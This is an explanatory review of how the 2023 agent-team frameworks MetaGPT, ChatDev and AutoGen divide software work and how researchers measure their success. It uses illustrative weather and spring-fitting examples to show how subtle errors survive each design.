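# Teams of Language-Model Agents in Software and Scientific Work: The Evidence from MetaGPT, AutoGen and ChatDev

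## What is a team of language-model agents?

A team of language-model agents is two or more AI programs that pass messages or files to one another to complete one task. Each agent runs on a language model and has its own job. One might write code, for example, while another tests it. Researchers also call such a team a multi-agent system. In 2023, three research groups published frameworks for building these teams. A framework is software that defines the agents and controls when each one acts and what information it receives. ChatDev, mainly from Tsinghua University, came out in July. MetaGPT, led by the company DeepWisdom, and AutoGen, led by Microsoft Research, followed in August.

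A language model continues text by predicting the next token (a short word or part of one), adding it to the text and repeating. Developers measure their use of a model in tokens and usually pay by the token. The model that drives the agents in a team is its base model. Models current in 2023 included OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1, all used in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ran its agents on GPT-3.5. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) used the stronger GPT-4, and Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) also had chat models like GPT-4 in mind for *AutoGen*. These models are now several generations old, so a failure in a 2023 experiment may come mainly from the model rather than the team.

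### One short run

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) defines a language-model agent by its starting instructions, its conversation so far, and its ability to act on its surroundings, for instance through tools. The instructions that give an agent its job in the team are called its role prompt. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format (a tool call), and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text.

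Suppose a user has a file of weather records and wants the average temperature for July. AutoGen's simplest arrangement would handle this with an "assistant" that writes code and a "user proxy" that runs it. The assistant's role prompt tells it to solve problems in Python, to fix its code if an error comes back, and to finish with an agreed closing word. Its first script averages a column named "temp", but when the user proxy runs it, Python reports that the file has no such column. The user proxy sends this error to the assistant, which writes a second script to list the column names. One is "t_max". The third script averages that column and prints 24.1, and the assistant reports 24.1 degrees as the July average.

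The answer is wrong because it is the average of the daily highs. Nothing crashed, and someone who saw only the final message would have no reason to doubt it. The mistake is visible in the trace, the full record of messages and actions in a run. Here the trace contains the role prompt, the request, three scripts, three outputs and the closing report.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop in symbols. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which begins with the task. The model chooses an action from that history, the environment returns an observation, and both join the history:

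$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

In the weather example, $a_1$ is the first script and $o_1$ is the error about the missing column. The history grows with every step, and the model has to read all of it each time, so later steps use more tokens than early ones.

Wu and colleagues would count the assistant and its user proxy as two agents, because an agent in AutoGen can run on a language model, a tool, a human or some mixture of these. Kim and colleagues would count one agent, because they reserve "multi-agent" for systems with several agents that each have a language model behind them. They treat one model calling tools in a loop as a single agent, even when it reviews its own work. The stricter definition is better for studying whether teams help, since otherwise every model with a code runner would be a team. The example would meet both definitions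 if it also had a reviewer, a second language model given a role prompt to compare each script with the user's request. The reviewer might also catch the confusion over "t_max". An agent or program that checks the work of others is called a verifier.

A team of more than two agents needs a topology, which is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next; in a star, every message passes through a coordinator; and in a loop, work goes back for revision. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds debates and open group discussions to these common forms. MetaGPT and ChatDev are mostly chains, with loops inside some of the steps, while AutoGen lets the developer choose.

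Some of these systems have less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, distinguishes workflows, where programmers fix the sequence of steps in code, from agents, where the model directs its own process. Although the literature calls MetaGPT and ChatDev multi-agent systems, they are closer to workflows by this definition, because their designers set the order of the phases in advance.

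### Why people expected teams to help

In 2023 the case for teams rested on intuition and what Wu and colleagues called "early evidence of promise". Part of the case was that models do better on a hard task when someone breaks it into easier ones. Qian and colleagues observed that turning a written request into working software in a single step was still a significant challenge, and a team is an obvious way to divide the job. But one agent can also work through a list of subtasks, so a gain from splitting the task is weak evidence for having several agents.

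A more specific reason for using a team was that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. In 2023, context windows were often too small for the whole history of a software project. Qian and colleagues therefore passed only the finished result of each phase to the next, without the discussion that produced it. They also expected agents to focus better with less material. Context windows have since grown, and Kim and colleagues list this among the reasons why the particular value of a team has become less clear.

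Agents can also work at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of its Research feature, in which a lead agent plans a search and creates subagents to carry it out in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window and summarizes its findings for the lead agent. MetaGPT and ChatDev gain little from this because their phases run one after another.

The last hope was that one agent would catch another's mistakes. Hong and colleagues worried about cascading errors, in which later steps build on an early false statement, and wanted agents with different specialties to verify intermediate results. But the first versions of MetaGPT missed some errors during review because the reviewing model hallucinated too. They responded by running the code, which produces error messages that don't depend on a model's review.

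A disadvantage of teams, however, is that their agents have to communicate. A single agent has its entire history available at every step, whereas members of a team have only what the others pass on. Each agent must compress its information into messages, and the resulting loss of detail is what Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax". Hong and colleagues compared the problem to the children's game of telephone, and made their agents exchange structured documents instead of chat. Messages also use tokens. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that could work and add complexity only when it measurably improves the result.

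### The stages of scientific work

A computational research project usually involves reading the literature, forming a hypothesis, writing code, running simulations, analysing data and writing up the results. The order is loose, since a strange result often sends the researcher back to the code or the hypothesis. *Collective Intelligence* (2025), a review of agent teams in science, divides research into similar stages, from literature review to peer review, and compares the promise of teams with their present state at each one. For reading, the promise is that specialised agents can each interpret papers using the concepts of one field and then combine their findings, but those concepts may not match. A biology agent may treat "energy" in terms of ATP and metabolism, while a physics agent treats it as a conserved quantity, and the two can exchange messages about it without detecting the difference.

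MetaGPT and ChatDev address one of these stages, writing code, and were designed with everyday software in mind. Hong and colleagues assembled 70 tasks for MetaGPT, including small games, image processing and data visualisation. For ChatDev, Qian and colleagues collected 1,200 requests under the headings Education, Work, Life, Game and Creation. A user can judge a game by playing it, but a simulation can run without crashing and still produce a plausible wrong number, like the 24.1 degrees above, and finding the error may take an expert. Success with everyday software is therefore only weak evidence of success with simulations.

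Wu and colleagues built AutoGen as a general toolkit and demonstrated it on mathematics, coding, question answering and operations research, among other things. A developer could use it at any stage of a research project, but would first have to design the team.

### How researchers measure success

The most common measure for code is pass@1, the share of programming problems that a system solves on its first attempt. It became standard through HumanEval, a set of 164 short, handwritten Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The system writes the rest, and its answer counts only if it passes every hidden test.

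That verdict is only as reliable as the tests, and HumanEval has fewer than eight per problem on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced a version with about 80 times as many, and pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% because some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

A model usually produces a different answer each time it runs, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. The general measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating $n$ answers to a problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

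$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78, with no change in the model. On HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

However, somebody has to recognise the correct answer among the hundred. A further-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with a hundred when Chen and colleagues used the hidden tests to select an answer. When they instead selected the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on the tests.

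When a question has a short final answer, a vote can select among several attempts. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, which samples several independent lines of reasoning from one model and takes the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the score of PaLM, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems. The right answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers differ enough from one another. The samples have no roles and exchange no messages, so voting is a demanding baseline for any team that uses a similar number of model calls. A team's pass@1 score doesn't show how many calls it used, because it counts only the final submission, however many drafts and reviews came before it.

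Hidden tests suit a single function, but Qian and colleagues considered them impractical to write for a whole application with windows and buttons. They instead measured executability, the share of generated programs that compile and run. The faulty weather script would count as a success on this measure because it runs. Hong and colleagues use the same word for a grade that people assign, from 1 for code that does not work to 4 for flawless code. A ChatDev score of 0.88 and a MetaGPT score of 3.75 therefore measure different things on different scales.

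Human grading comes closer to what a user cares about, but it is slow. Hong and colleagues had people grade programs from only seven of their 70 tasks; they also counted the manual corrections that each program needed. A faster substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output or chooses the better of two. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. But all three models in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* showed a strong position bias, and most of them favoured whichever answer came first. That paper had too little data to determine whether judges also prefer their own writing, but *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* lists that preference as a documented bias, at 10–25%. Much of this research concerns fluent text. *AgentJudgeBench*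 (2026) treats grading tool calls as a separate problem because a call can be wrong in several connected ways at once.

Researchers who label failures in traces, whether by hand or with a judge, need to know if two labellers would agree. Raw agreement flatters them when a failure is rare. Say two people each flag 10 of 100 traces, with 5 flagged by both. They agree on 90 traces, which sounds impressive, but at those rates chance alone would produce agreement on 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2025), it is

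$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The two labellers in the example get 0.44.

These scores mean little for a team without a single-agent baseline, the result of one agent on the same task. The choice of that agent can decide the outcome of the comparison. Qian and colleagues compared ChatDev with GPT-Engineer, which produces its program in one step of reasoning, while ChatDev's agents could revise theirs over many rounds. Kim and colleagues object that earlier studies often changed the prompts, tools or computing budget along with the number of agents, so any of these changes could explain a difference in scores.

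## How do MetaGPT and ChatDev divide the work of a software team?

MetaGPT and ChatDev both imitate a small software company. The user types a sentence or two, and agents with job titles work through the request in an order the designers set in advance, producing a folder of code. The two systems differ mainly in how one agent's work reaches the next. MetaGPT's agents write documents for one another, while ChatDev's agents talk in pairs, and each pair passes on what it agreed.

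As a hypothetical example, a physics student has hung weights from a spring and measured how far it stretched. The student asks for a Python program that reads the table of measurements, fits a straight line and plots it. The student also mentions that the third column gives the uncertainty of each reading.

| Load (newtons) | Extension (cm) | Uncertainty (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
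| 3 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

The remark about the third column matters a great deal. An ordinary fit picks the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ that minimise the squared distances between the line and the readings. A weighted fit first divides each distance by the uncertainty $\sigma_i$, so that doubtful readings count for less:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_i (y_i - a - b x_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{weighted: } \sum_i \left(\frac{y_i - a - b x_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

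For this table, the ordinary slope is 3.5 centimetres per newton and the weighted slope is 2.02, because the weighted fit gives the third reading almost no weight. A program using either fit would run and draw a believable line, so the uncertainty column is a good detail to track through each system. The rest of the spring example is an illustration and doesn't come from a real run, though its steps follow the published designs.

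### MetaGPT: an assembly line of documents

Hong and colleagues start from the standard operating procedures (SOPs) of human companies, which specify who does what and what each finished piece of work must contain. In a software firm, for instance, a product manager turns customers' wishes into a product requirements document (PRD) with a standard structure. MetaGPT builds such procedures into prompts. Each role prompt contains a name, a job, a goal and some constraints, and a schema sets the format of the agent's output. Hong and colleagues summarize this as "Code = SOP(Team)", meaning that a team produces code by following a procedure. The roles also have different tools; for example, the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code.

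The Product Manager goes first and writes the PRD. A sample PRD from Hong and colleagues begins with the original request and some product goals, followed by user stories, which are one-sentence wishes in the form "As a user, I want...", and a comparison with five existing products. The full document also has a requirement analysis, a pool of requirements and a chart that places the competing products in four quadrants. For the spring program, the comparison might cover spreadsheets and plotting packages, though a program of perhaps forty lines of Python hardly needs one. The most important entry is a line in the requirement pool such as "weight each reading by its uncertainty". If the Product Manager writes only "fit a line to the data", the weighting could be lost after a single step.

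The Architect reads the PRD and turns it into a system design. The design has a few sentences on the general approach, including which software libraries to use, followed by a list of files and a definition of the data structures and interfaces. An interface specifies what a function takes in and what it gives back. The Architect also draws a diagram of the order in which the parts of the program call each other. For the spring, the design might have one file for reading the table, one for fitting, with a function `fit_line(x, y, sigma)`, and one for plotting.

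The Project Manager breaks the design into a task list, making each code file a separate task for an Engineer. By this stage, according to Hong and colleagues, an Engineer needs only "fundamental development skills", because the files and function definitions already exist. The arrangement is meant to settle the difficult decisions early and leave small, well-defined jobs for later. It also makes it hard for the Engineer to correct a bad early decision. For example, an Engineer assigned `fit_line(x, y)`, with no `sigma` parameter, can implement it correctly and still give the student the wrong slope.

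The QA (quality assurance) Engineer comes last, writing unit tests and looking for bugs. A unit test is a short program that calls one part of the code with a known input and compares the result with the expected one.

Across Hong and colleagues' 70 tasks, a basic version of MetaGPT wrote more lines of documentation than code. It averaged three documents per project, totaling 240 lines, and about 192 lines of code.

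#### Who reads what, and when

The agents publish these documents to a shared message pool instead of sending them directly to one another. The Architect and the Engineer both need the PRD, for example, and each can look it up there without having to ask for it and wait for a reply. But an agent that read the entire pool would have to search through a lot of irrelevant material to find its own task, so Hong and colleagues had each role subscribe only to the kinds of message that concern it. An agent acts only when all the inputs it depends on have arrived.

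Defining a role in MetaGPT can take as few as ten lines of code, according to DeepWisdom's tutorial *Multi Agent 101*. The developer lists the actions the role can perform, then uses the `_watch` command to specify which messages trigger it. The tutorial's simple coder watches for a user requirement, so it starts work when the user posts an instruction.

This rule is enough to set the order in which the agents work. In the spring example, the student's request would trigger the Product Manager, whose PRD would trigger the Architect, whose design would trigger the Project Manager. No agent has to decide whose turn it is. The drawback is that information flows mostly one way. Hong and colleagues give the example of an Architect that follows the PRD but has less use for documents from the QA Engineer. If the QA Engineer reported that the fitting function had no place for uncertainties, an Architect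 with those subscriptions would not receive the report.

#### The test-and-debug loop

MetaGPT has one loop, which Hong and colleagues added to supplement the model's own reviews. The Engineer writes code from the product requirements document and the system design, then writes and runs unit tests. If a test fails, the Engineer looks through the earlier messages in its memory, compares the code with both documents, corrects it and tries again. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries.

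The loop's weakness is that the same agent writes both the code and the tests. An obvious test for the spring program would supply three points exactly on the line $y = 2x$ and check that the slope is 2. The weighted and unweighted programs would both pass, because weights make no difference when the points fit a line exactly. The loop would catch a missing library or a misspelled column name, but it could easily miss the wrong fit.

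A worked example from Hong and colleagues contains two slips of this sort. The user asks for an application "such that you can draw an image with it", but under "Original Requirements" the PRD describes a colour meter that reports the colour under the mouse pointer. The Architect's design is also for a colour meter, and its section for anything unclear says only that the requirement is clear. The finished product is nevertheless a working drawing program, so the example probably mixes documents from two runs. Still, it shows how authoritative a wrong document would look to the next agent, because the document is tidy and every heading is filled in.

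The other slip is in the QA Engineer's tests for `ColorPicker`, a class (a reusable unit of code) that the Engineer has put in its own file. The line that would load the class is disabled, next to a comment that suggests moving the class into a separate file. As printed, the tests would stop with an error before checking anything. The QA Engineer seems not to have followed the file layout that the Architect had specified two documents earlier.

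### ChatDev: a chain of conversations

Qian and colleagues organise ChatDev by the waterfall model, in which each phase of a software project finishes before the next begins. Their "chat chain" has three phases: design, coding and testing. Design is a single subtask. Coding has two subtasks, writing a first version and then completing it. Testing also has two, a code review, in which agents read the program without running it, and a system test, in which they run it.

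In ChatDev, two agents work on each subtask: an instructor, which says what to do, and an assistant, which proposes a solution. For example, a reviewer and a programmer handle the code review, and a tester and a programmer handle the system test. Qian and colleagues chose pairs because reaching agreement is simpler with two agents than with a larger group.

*Think-on-Process* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper co-written by ChatDev's lead author, describes a slightly larger company, with a fourth phase for writing documentation. It lists seven roles: three chief officers (executive, product and technology), a programmer, a reviewer, a designer and a tester. In this account, the chief executive and the chief technology officer discuss the design.

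Conversations between two chat models tend to go wrong. Qian and colleagues mention agents that swap roles, repeat instructions or send fake replies. ChatDev tries to prevent this with a pair of prompts at the start of each subtask. This technique, called inception prompting, comes from an earlier role-playing framework. The two prompts are almost symmetrical, and both cover the goal of the subtask, the two roles, the available tools, the message format, the stopping conditions and the behaviour to avoid. The conversation then runs automatically.

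In the spring example, the chief executive might open the design phase with the student's request. The chief technology officer might then propose a Python program with a window and a button for choosing the file, even though the student never asked for a window. Qian and colleagues found that their agents often added features that the user hadn't requested, and that a programmer agent was more likely to build a graphical interface if its role prompt included a preference for them.

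The programmer then writes a first version, in which the plotting function may be an empty placeholder. The completion subtask is meant to fill such gaps. In the code review, the reviewer might point out that an empty row in the table would crash the program. In the system test, the program might fail because Python cannot find a module it needs, and the tester and programmer would work on the error together. Missing modules made up almost 46% of the errors that Qian and colleagues recorded during testing.

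#### When a conversation stops

When the two agents agree, the assistant begins its reply with a fixed marker that identifies the solution. Qian and colleagues also end a subtask after two rounds of modification leave the code unchanged, and they limit each subtask to ten rounds of communication.

Suppose the reviewer's first three comments on the spring program each lead to a change and the next two lead to none. The review then ends, after five rounds. Stopping after two rounds without a change is a sensible way to end a conversation that is no longer productive, and it saves tokens, but it doesn't show that the program is correct. If neither agent mentions the third column, a program that ignores it can remain unchanged just as easily as one that uses it. The limit of ten rounds may also be too low for a program with eleven separate problems.

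#### What the agents remember

To fit the small context windows of 2023, ChatDev has two kinds of memory. Short-term memory covers the current phase. If $I^i_t$ is the instructor's message in round $t$ of phase $i$, and $A^i_t$ is the assistant's reply, Qian and colleagues define it as the list of all exchanges so far:

$$\mathcal{M}^i_t = \langle (I^i_1, A^i_1), (I^i_2, A^i_2), \ldots, (I^i_t, A^i_t) \rangle$$

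The instructor uses this list to write its next message. The assistant uses the same list plus the new message to reply, and ChatDev then adds both messages to the end of the list.

Long-term memory covers the phases that have already finished, and it is much thinner:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{M}}^i = \bigcup_{j=1}^{i} \tau\!\left(\mathcal{M}^j_{|\mathcal{M}^j|}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{M}^j|$ is the number of the last round in phase $j$, and $\tau$ extracts the solution from the finished conversation. The formula collects one solution from each phase up to phase $i$ and drops everything else. The next phase starts from this collection and a fresh prompt.

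What $\tau$ extracts matters a great deal, because later agents cannot go back to the conversation. Suppose the chief technology officer suggests an ordinary fit, the chief executive objects that the readings are not equally reliable, and the two settle on a weighted fit. If the extracted solution mentions the weighting, the programmer will know about it. If the solution is only "a Python program that fits and plots a line", the programmer will not learn of the objection or the weighting.

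Lin and colleagues describe a safeguard for cases where the agents have agreed but the assistant has not put the conclusion in the required form. ChatDev then prompts the assistant to reread the dialogue and derive a conclusion from it, which ensures that the next phase receives something usable. That conclusion includes the weighting only if the model picks it out of the dialogue.

#### Communicative dehallucination

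Qian and colleagues use "coding hallucination" for code that is incomplete, does not run or does not match the request. They trace much of it to vague instructions. A programmer told to "improve the error handling" has to guess what the reviewer has in mind, and a language model will guess without asking. To address this, they have the assistant ask for details before it answers.

They write the ordinary pattern of conversation like this:

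$$\langle\, I \to A,\;\; A \leadsto I \,\rangle_{\circlearrowleft}$$

The straight arrow is an instruction and the wavy arrow is a response. The instructor $I$ instructs the assistant $A$, the assistant responds, and the circular arrow means that the pair repeats this. With communicative dehallucination, a second loop appears inside the first:

$$\langle\, I \to A,\;\; \langle\, A \to I,\;\; I \leadsto A \,\rangle_{\circlearrowleft},\;\; A \leadsto I \,\rangle_{\circlearrowleft}$$

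The instructor still begins, but the assistant then temporarily takes the instructor's role by sending a request of its own ($A \to I$), and the instructor responds ($I \leadsto A$). They can repeat this inner exchange several times before the assistant answers the original instruction ($A \leadsto I$). The outer loop can then start again.

The reviewer of the spring program might say that it should read the table more safely. The programmer would ask which function to change and which library to use. The reviewer might reply that `load_table` should use `read_csv` from pandas, a common data library, and the programmer would make that change. Qian and colleagues give a similar example, in which the assistant asks for the exact name of an outside library and its relevant class. The method needs many rounds because it deals with one concrete problem at a time. They enable it for code completion,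 review and testing.

The method can do less than its name suggests. A question makes an instruction more precise, but the answer comes from another agent with the same base model and much the same information. Suppose the programmer asks the reviewer whether the student's uncertainties are standard deviations or the widest possible errors. Only the student knows, and the student is not in the conversation, so the reviewer may make up an answer. The method is most useful when the instructor has the missing detail, as when the tester has an error message.

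### Documents or dialogue?

Each group criticizes the other's approach. Hong and colleagues worry about idle chatter, and give the imaginary example of an architect who answers a product manager's greeting with "Great! Have you had lunch?" Qian and colleagues object that MetaGPT's agents follow static instructions from human experts, whereas agents in a dialogue can propose a solution and keep refining it.

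In practice, the two designs are closer than they seem. ChatDev also hands over a finished piece of text or code at the end of each phase, a kind of document without prescribed headings. The systems differ mainly in what they keep and in whether an agent can ask a question.

MetaGPT keeps everything that its agents publish. If the system design leaves out uncertainties that the PRD mentions, the Engineer can still find them in the PRD, and its debugging step includes a comparison with that document. Anything the forms have no room for is lost. The Product Manager may have been unsure what the third column meant, or may have weighed two readings of the request before choosing one, but a list of requirements will usually include only the choice. The Architect can't easily ask about the doubt, either. Hong and colleagues see an advantage in the message pool because agents no longer need to question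 each other and wait for answers. That saves time when the documents are complete, and they say that theirs contain "all necessary information". But no form can guarantee that for every request, and the colour meter example fits the claim poorly.

ChatDev has the opposite strengths. Within a subtask, the agents can question each other until a vague point becomes clear, which the spring program needs. But at the end of the phase, the system discards the reasons, the rejected options and any detail missing from the final answer. A later programmer may unknowingly bring back the ordinary fit that an earlier pair had rejected.

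Neither system, in its basic form, asks the student follow-up questions. A single question about the third column might help more than another round of review.

The original experiments can't settle whether agents hand over work better through documents or dialogue. Each group reports that its own system beat the other, but the systems also differ in their roles, prompts and checks. Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT without some of its roles and without the debugging loop. Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev without some phases, without its role descriptions and without dehallucination. Neither group compared documents with dialogue in the same system while keeping everything else unchanged.

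Both designs also fix the order of work, a weakness that Lin and colleagues criticise. Developers write the phases into the framework's code, so a short script and a large application go through the same process. In the alternative that Lin and colleagues propose, a language model plans a suitable sequence of phases for each task, and ChatDev follows it. One task might go from design to coding to testing, while another gets an extra phase between design and coding.

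That flexibility led to some plans that put testing before coding and others that contained invented phases, such as "UsernameSet", which has no meaning in software development. Lin and colleagues had to record which sequences led to programs that compiled and use those to guide later plans. A fixed order includes steps the spring program doesn't need, such as a market analysis, but it always puts coding before testing, which had some value with the models of 2023.

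### What the two projects became

The code for MetaGPT and ChatDev was released on 30 June 2023. By 2026, MetaGPT had become a commercial product whose agents were still organized like a company, while ChatDev had become a general tool with the company as one of its templates.

#### From MetaGPT to Atoms

The open-source version of MetaGPT developed quickly for about a year. Hong and colleagues list the main changes on the software's package page. In December 2023 they added incremental development as an experimental feature. The February 2024 release let users assign different language models to different roles and introduced Data Interpreter, an agent for data science. Version 0.8.0 followed in March. Later that year the group introduced AFlow, a method for generating agent workflows automatically, which was a change of direction because they had originally written the procedure by hand.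 In October 2026 the newest release was still 0.8.2, and the latest project news was the launch of a commercial product, MGX (MetaGPT X), on 19 February 2025.

MGX brought MetaGPT's approach to people who don't program. Its makers' launch post on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, described a team with a leader, a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a data analyst. This team left out the Project Manager and QA Engineer that MetaGPT had in 2023. According to company figures in The Star's *Ant-backed Chinese AI agent developer DeepWisdom aims to help solo entrepreneurs* (2026), MGX had 500,000 registered users within a month and annual recurring revenue of US$1 million. Reviewers on Product Hunt liked its fast prototyping and good requirements documents, but complained of bugs that could break a project, weak handling of context and the cost of credits.

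DeepWisdom replaced MGX with Atoms on 13 January 2026, as KrASIA's *From MetaGPT to Atoms, DeepWisdom leads China's push into vibe coding* reports. The company has also become more ambitious, and now advertises a "Vibe Business Team" in Atoms that will turn an idea into a profitable company.

The current team clearly descends from the original. Atoms' *Mike, AI Team Leader* describes eight specialists with human first names. Emma writes the PRD, Bob designs the architecture and Alex writes the code, just as the Product Manager, Architect and Engineer did. Iris does market research beforehand, and Sarah, Adrian and David handle search-engine optimisation, advertising and analytics. Mike leads the team, splits the request into a plan and decides which agent should work on each part, which moves the design from a chain towards a star with Mike at the centre.

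Mike also stops at major decisions and asks the user to approve the direction, the scope, the technology and the launch. This directly addresses a limitation Hong and colleagues listed for the first MetaGPT, that its agents were difficult to interrupt. For the spring program, an approval step would give the student a chance to notice that the plan didn't mention uncertainties, but only if the plan were short and clear enough. Atoms presents all this as a selling point against rival tools and gives no test results for it.

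#### From a virtual company to ChatDev 2.0

ChatDev stayed closer to research, though its first additions were practical. OpenBMB, the open-source group that hosts the project, records its history in *ChatDev 2.0* (2026). From September 2023, a user could join the team as the reviewer and make suggestions to the programmer. From November, the agents could also work on existing code instead of always starting from scratch.

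The researchers then began to move away from the fixed chain. Experiential Co-Learning, from December 2023, let agents collect and reuse shortcuts from earlier projects so that they repeated fewer mistakes. In June 2024 the group introduced MacNet, which arranges agents in a network where work can branch and merge but never loops back. OpenBMB says that MacNet can support more than a thousand agents. In May 2025 the group introduced a "puppeteer" design, in which a central coordinator learns to choose which agent should act next through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The design aims to improve reasoning with less computation, and it addresses Lin and colleagues' complaint about a process written into code.

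ChatDev 2.0, also known as DevAll, followed on 7 January 2026. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* describes it as a move from a virtual software company to a general platform for coordinating agents. Users define the agents and the workflow without programming, either through simple configuration or by dragging boxes on a visual canvas. During a run, they can follow its progress, inspect intermediate results and give feedback. The ready-made workflows include data visualisation, 3D modelling, online research and teaching videos.

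ChatDev's original software company is now maintained on a separate branch of the code. The new platform also includes a version of it among its templates, as a single file called `ChatDev_v1.yaml`. A user who wanted the spring program could start from that file and add an agent whose only job is to compare the finished code with the student's request. In 2023, changing the team this way meant editing ChatDev's configuration files. AutoGen users designed their own teams from the beginning.

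## How does AutoGen let developers build their own teams?

In AutoGen, the developer decides how many agents a team has, what each can do and who replies to whom. The toolkit doesn't impose a company structure or a fixed order of work. Wu and colleagues contrast it with MetaGPT, which they call a specialised solution for one scenario. When they gave MetaGPT a mathematics problem, it began developing software and usually didn't solve the problem. A developer using AutoGen can choose a team that suits the task, but the toolkit doesn't guarantee a good choice.

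### The two basic agents

Developers build AutoGen teams from conversable agents, which are implemented in the `ConversableAgent` class. Each agent has a role, exchanges messages with other agents and keeps a record of those messages. AutoGen supplies two ready-made versions, the assistant and the user proxy from the weather example.

According to Microsoft's developer reference page *agentchat.assistant_agent*, the `AssistantAgent` by default neither runs the code it writes nor asks a human for input. The `UserProxyAgent` normally asks a person what to reply, and if the person enters nothing, it runs any code in the message it received. Wu and colleagues advise developers to try this pair first, because it can solve many problems without further customisation.

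### The automatic reply loop

Wu and colleagues call their method conversation programming. The developer specifies what each agent does to produce a reply (the computation) and when it does so (the control flow). By default, an agent that receives a message calls its `generate_reply` function and returns the result to the sender, unless a stopping condition applies, so the developer doesn't need a separate program to direct the conversation.

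Suppose the physics student with the spring measurements uses an assistant and a user proxy. The student has switched off requests for human input and set the user proxy to stop at any message ending in "TERMINATE". A run might go like this:

1. The user proxy sends the student's request, including the remark that the third column gives the uncertainty of each reading.
2. The assistant's model writes a script that reads the table, fits a line and plots it.
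3. The user proxy runs the script. Python can't find the pandas library, so the user proxy returns the error message.
4. The assistant rewrites the script without pandas.
5. The user proxy runs the new script, which saves a plot and prints a slope of 3.5. It returns this output.
6. The assistant reports the slope and ends its message with "TERMINATE". The user proxy recognises the word and sends no reply.

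The student wanted the weighted slope, 2.02. In ChatDev, the remark about uncertainties could disappear between phases, but here it stays in the conversation and the assistant fails to act on it. The user proxy can't point out the mistake because it has no language model and returns only what Python prints.

### Control in English and control in Python

A developer can steer this loop with instructions to the model or with ordinary code. For example, the assistant's default role prompt tells the model to fix errors, to finish with "TERMINATE", and to present code in a form that the user proxy can run. In Python, the developer can control settings such as the stopping condition and the maximum number of automatic replies.

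English instructions are easy to write, but a model may ignore or misread them. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed instructions better than GPT-3.5, though models did not follow every instruction perfectly. Instructions can also be ambiguous. A physicist would take "Weight each reading by its uncertainty" to mean that doubtful readings should count less. Taken literally, it gives them more weight, and the slope for the student's table comes out at about 3.8.

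Python code does exactly what the developer wrote, even in cases the developer didn't foresee. The student could register a custom reply function that rejects any script without the word `sigma`. A script that mentions `sigma` only in a comment would pass, while a correct script that calls the same column `err` would fail.

The two kinds of control can also fail to match. In an early version of the code, Microsoft's default test stopped the conversation only if the whole message was "TERMINATE". A message with the slope followed by "TERMINATE" would not have ended the conversation, so the agents would have kept exchanging messages. If the test instead looks for the word anywhere in a message, and the assistant sends a script with "TERMINATE" below it, the conversation ends before the user proxy runs the script.

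When code can check a rule exactly, using it is safer than relying on instructions to the agents. Wu and colleagues built a chess game in which a board agent checked every move against the standard rules and made the player try again after an illegal one. When they removed this agent and only told the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game.

Developers can combine the two methods. In one of Wu and colleagues' mathematics examples, an assistant working with a student can call a function that brings in an expert, who has their own assistant. The model decides whether to call the function, and Python code carries out the call.

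### Group chat

With three or more agents, replying to the sender no longer determines who should speak next. AutoGen's group chat therefore adds a `GroupChatManager`, which repeatedly selects a speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to the other agents. All the agents share one conversation, whereas MetaGPT's agents subscribe only to the kinds of message they need.

AG2's *GroupChat*, a guide from an offshoot of AutoGen that kept this design, lists several ways to select the next speaker. By default, the manager uses a language model to choose, based on a short description of each agent. If the developer hasn't written a description, the manager uses the agent's role prompt, which may suit this purpose poorly. The agents can also speak in a fixed order or at random, a person can choose each time, or the developer can write a selection function.

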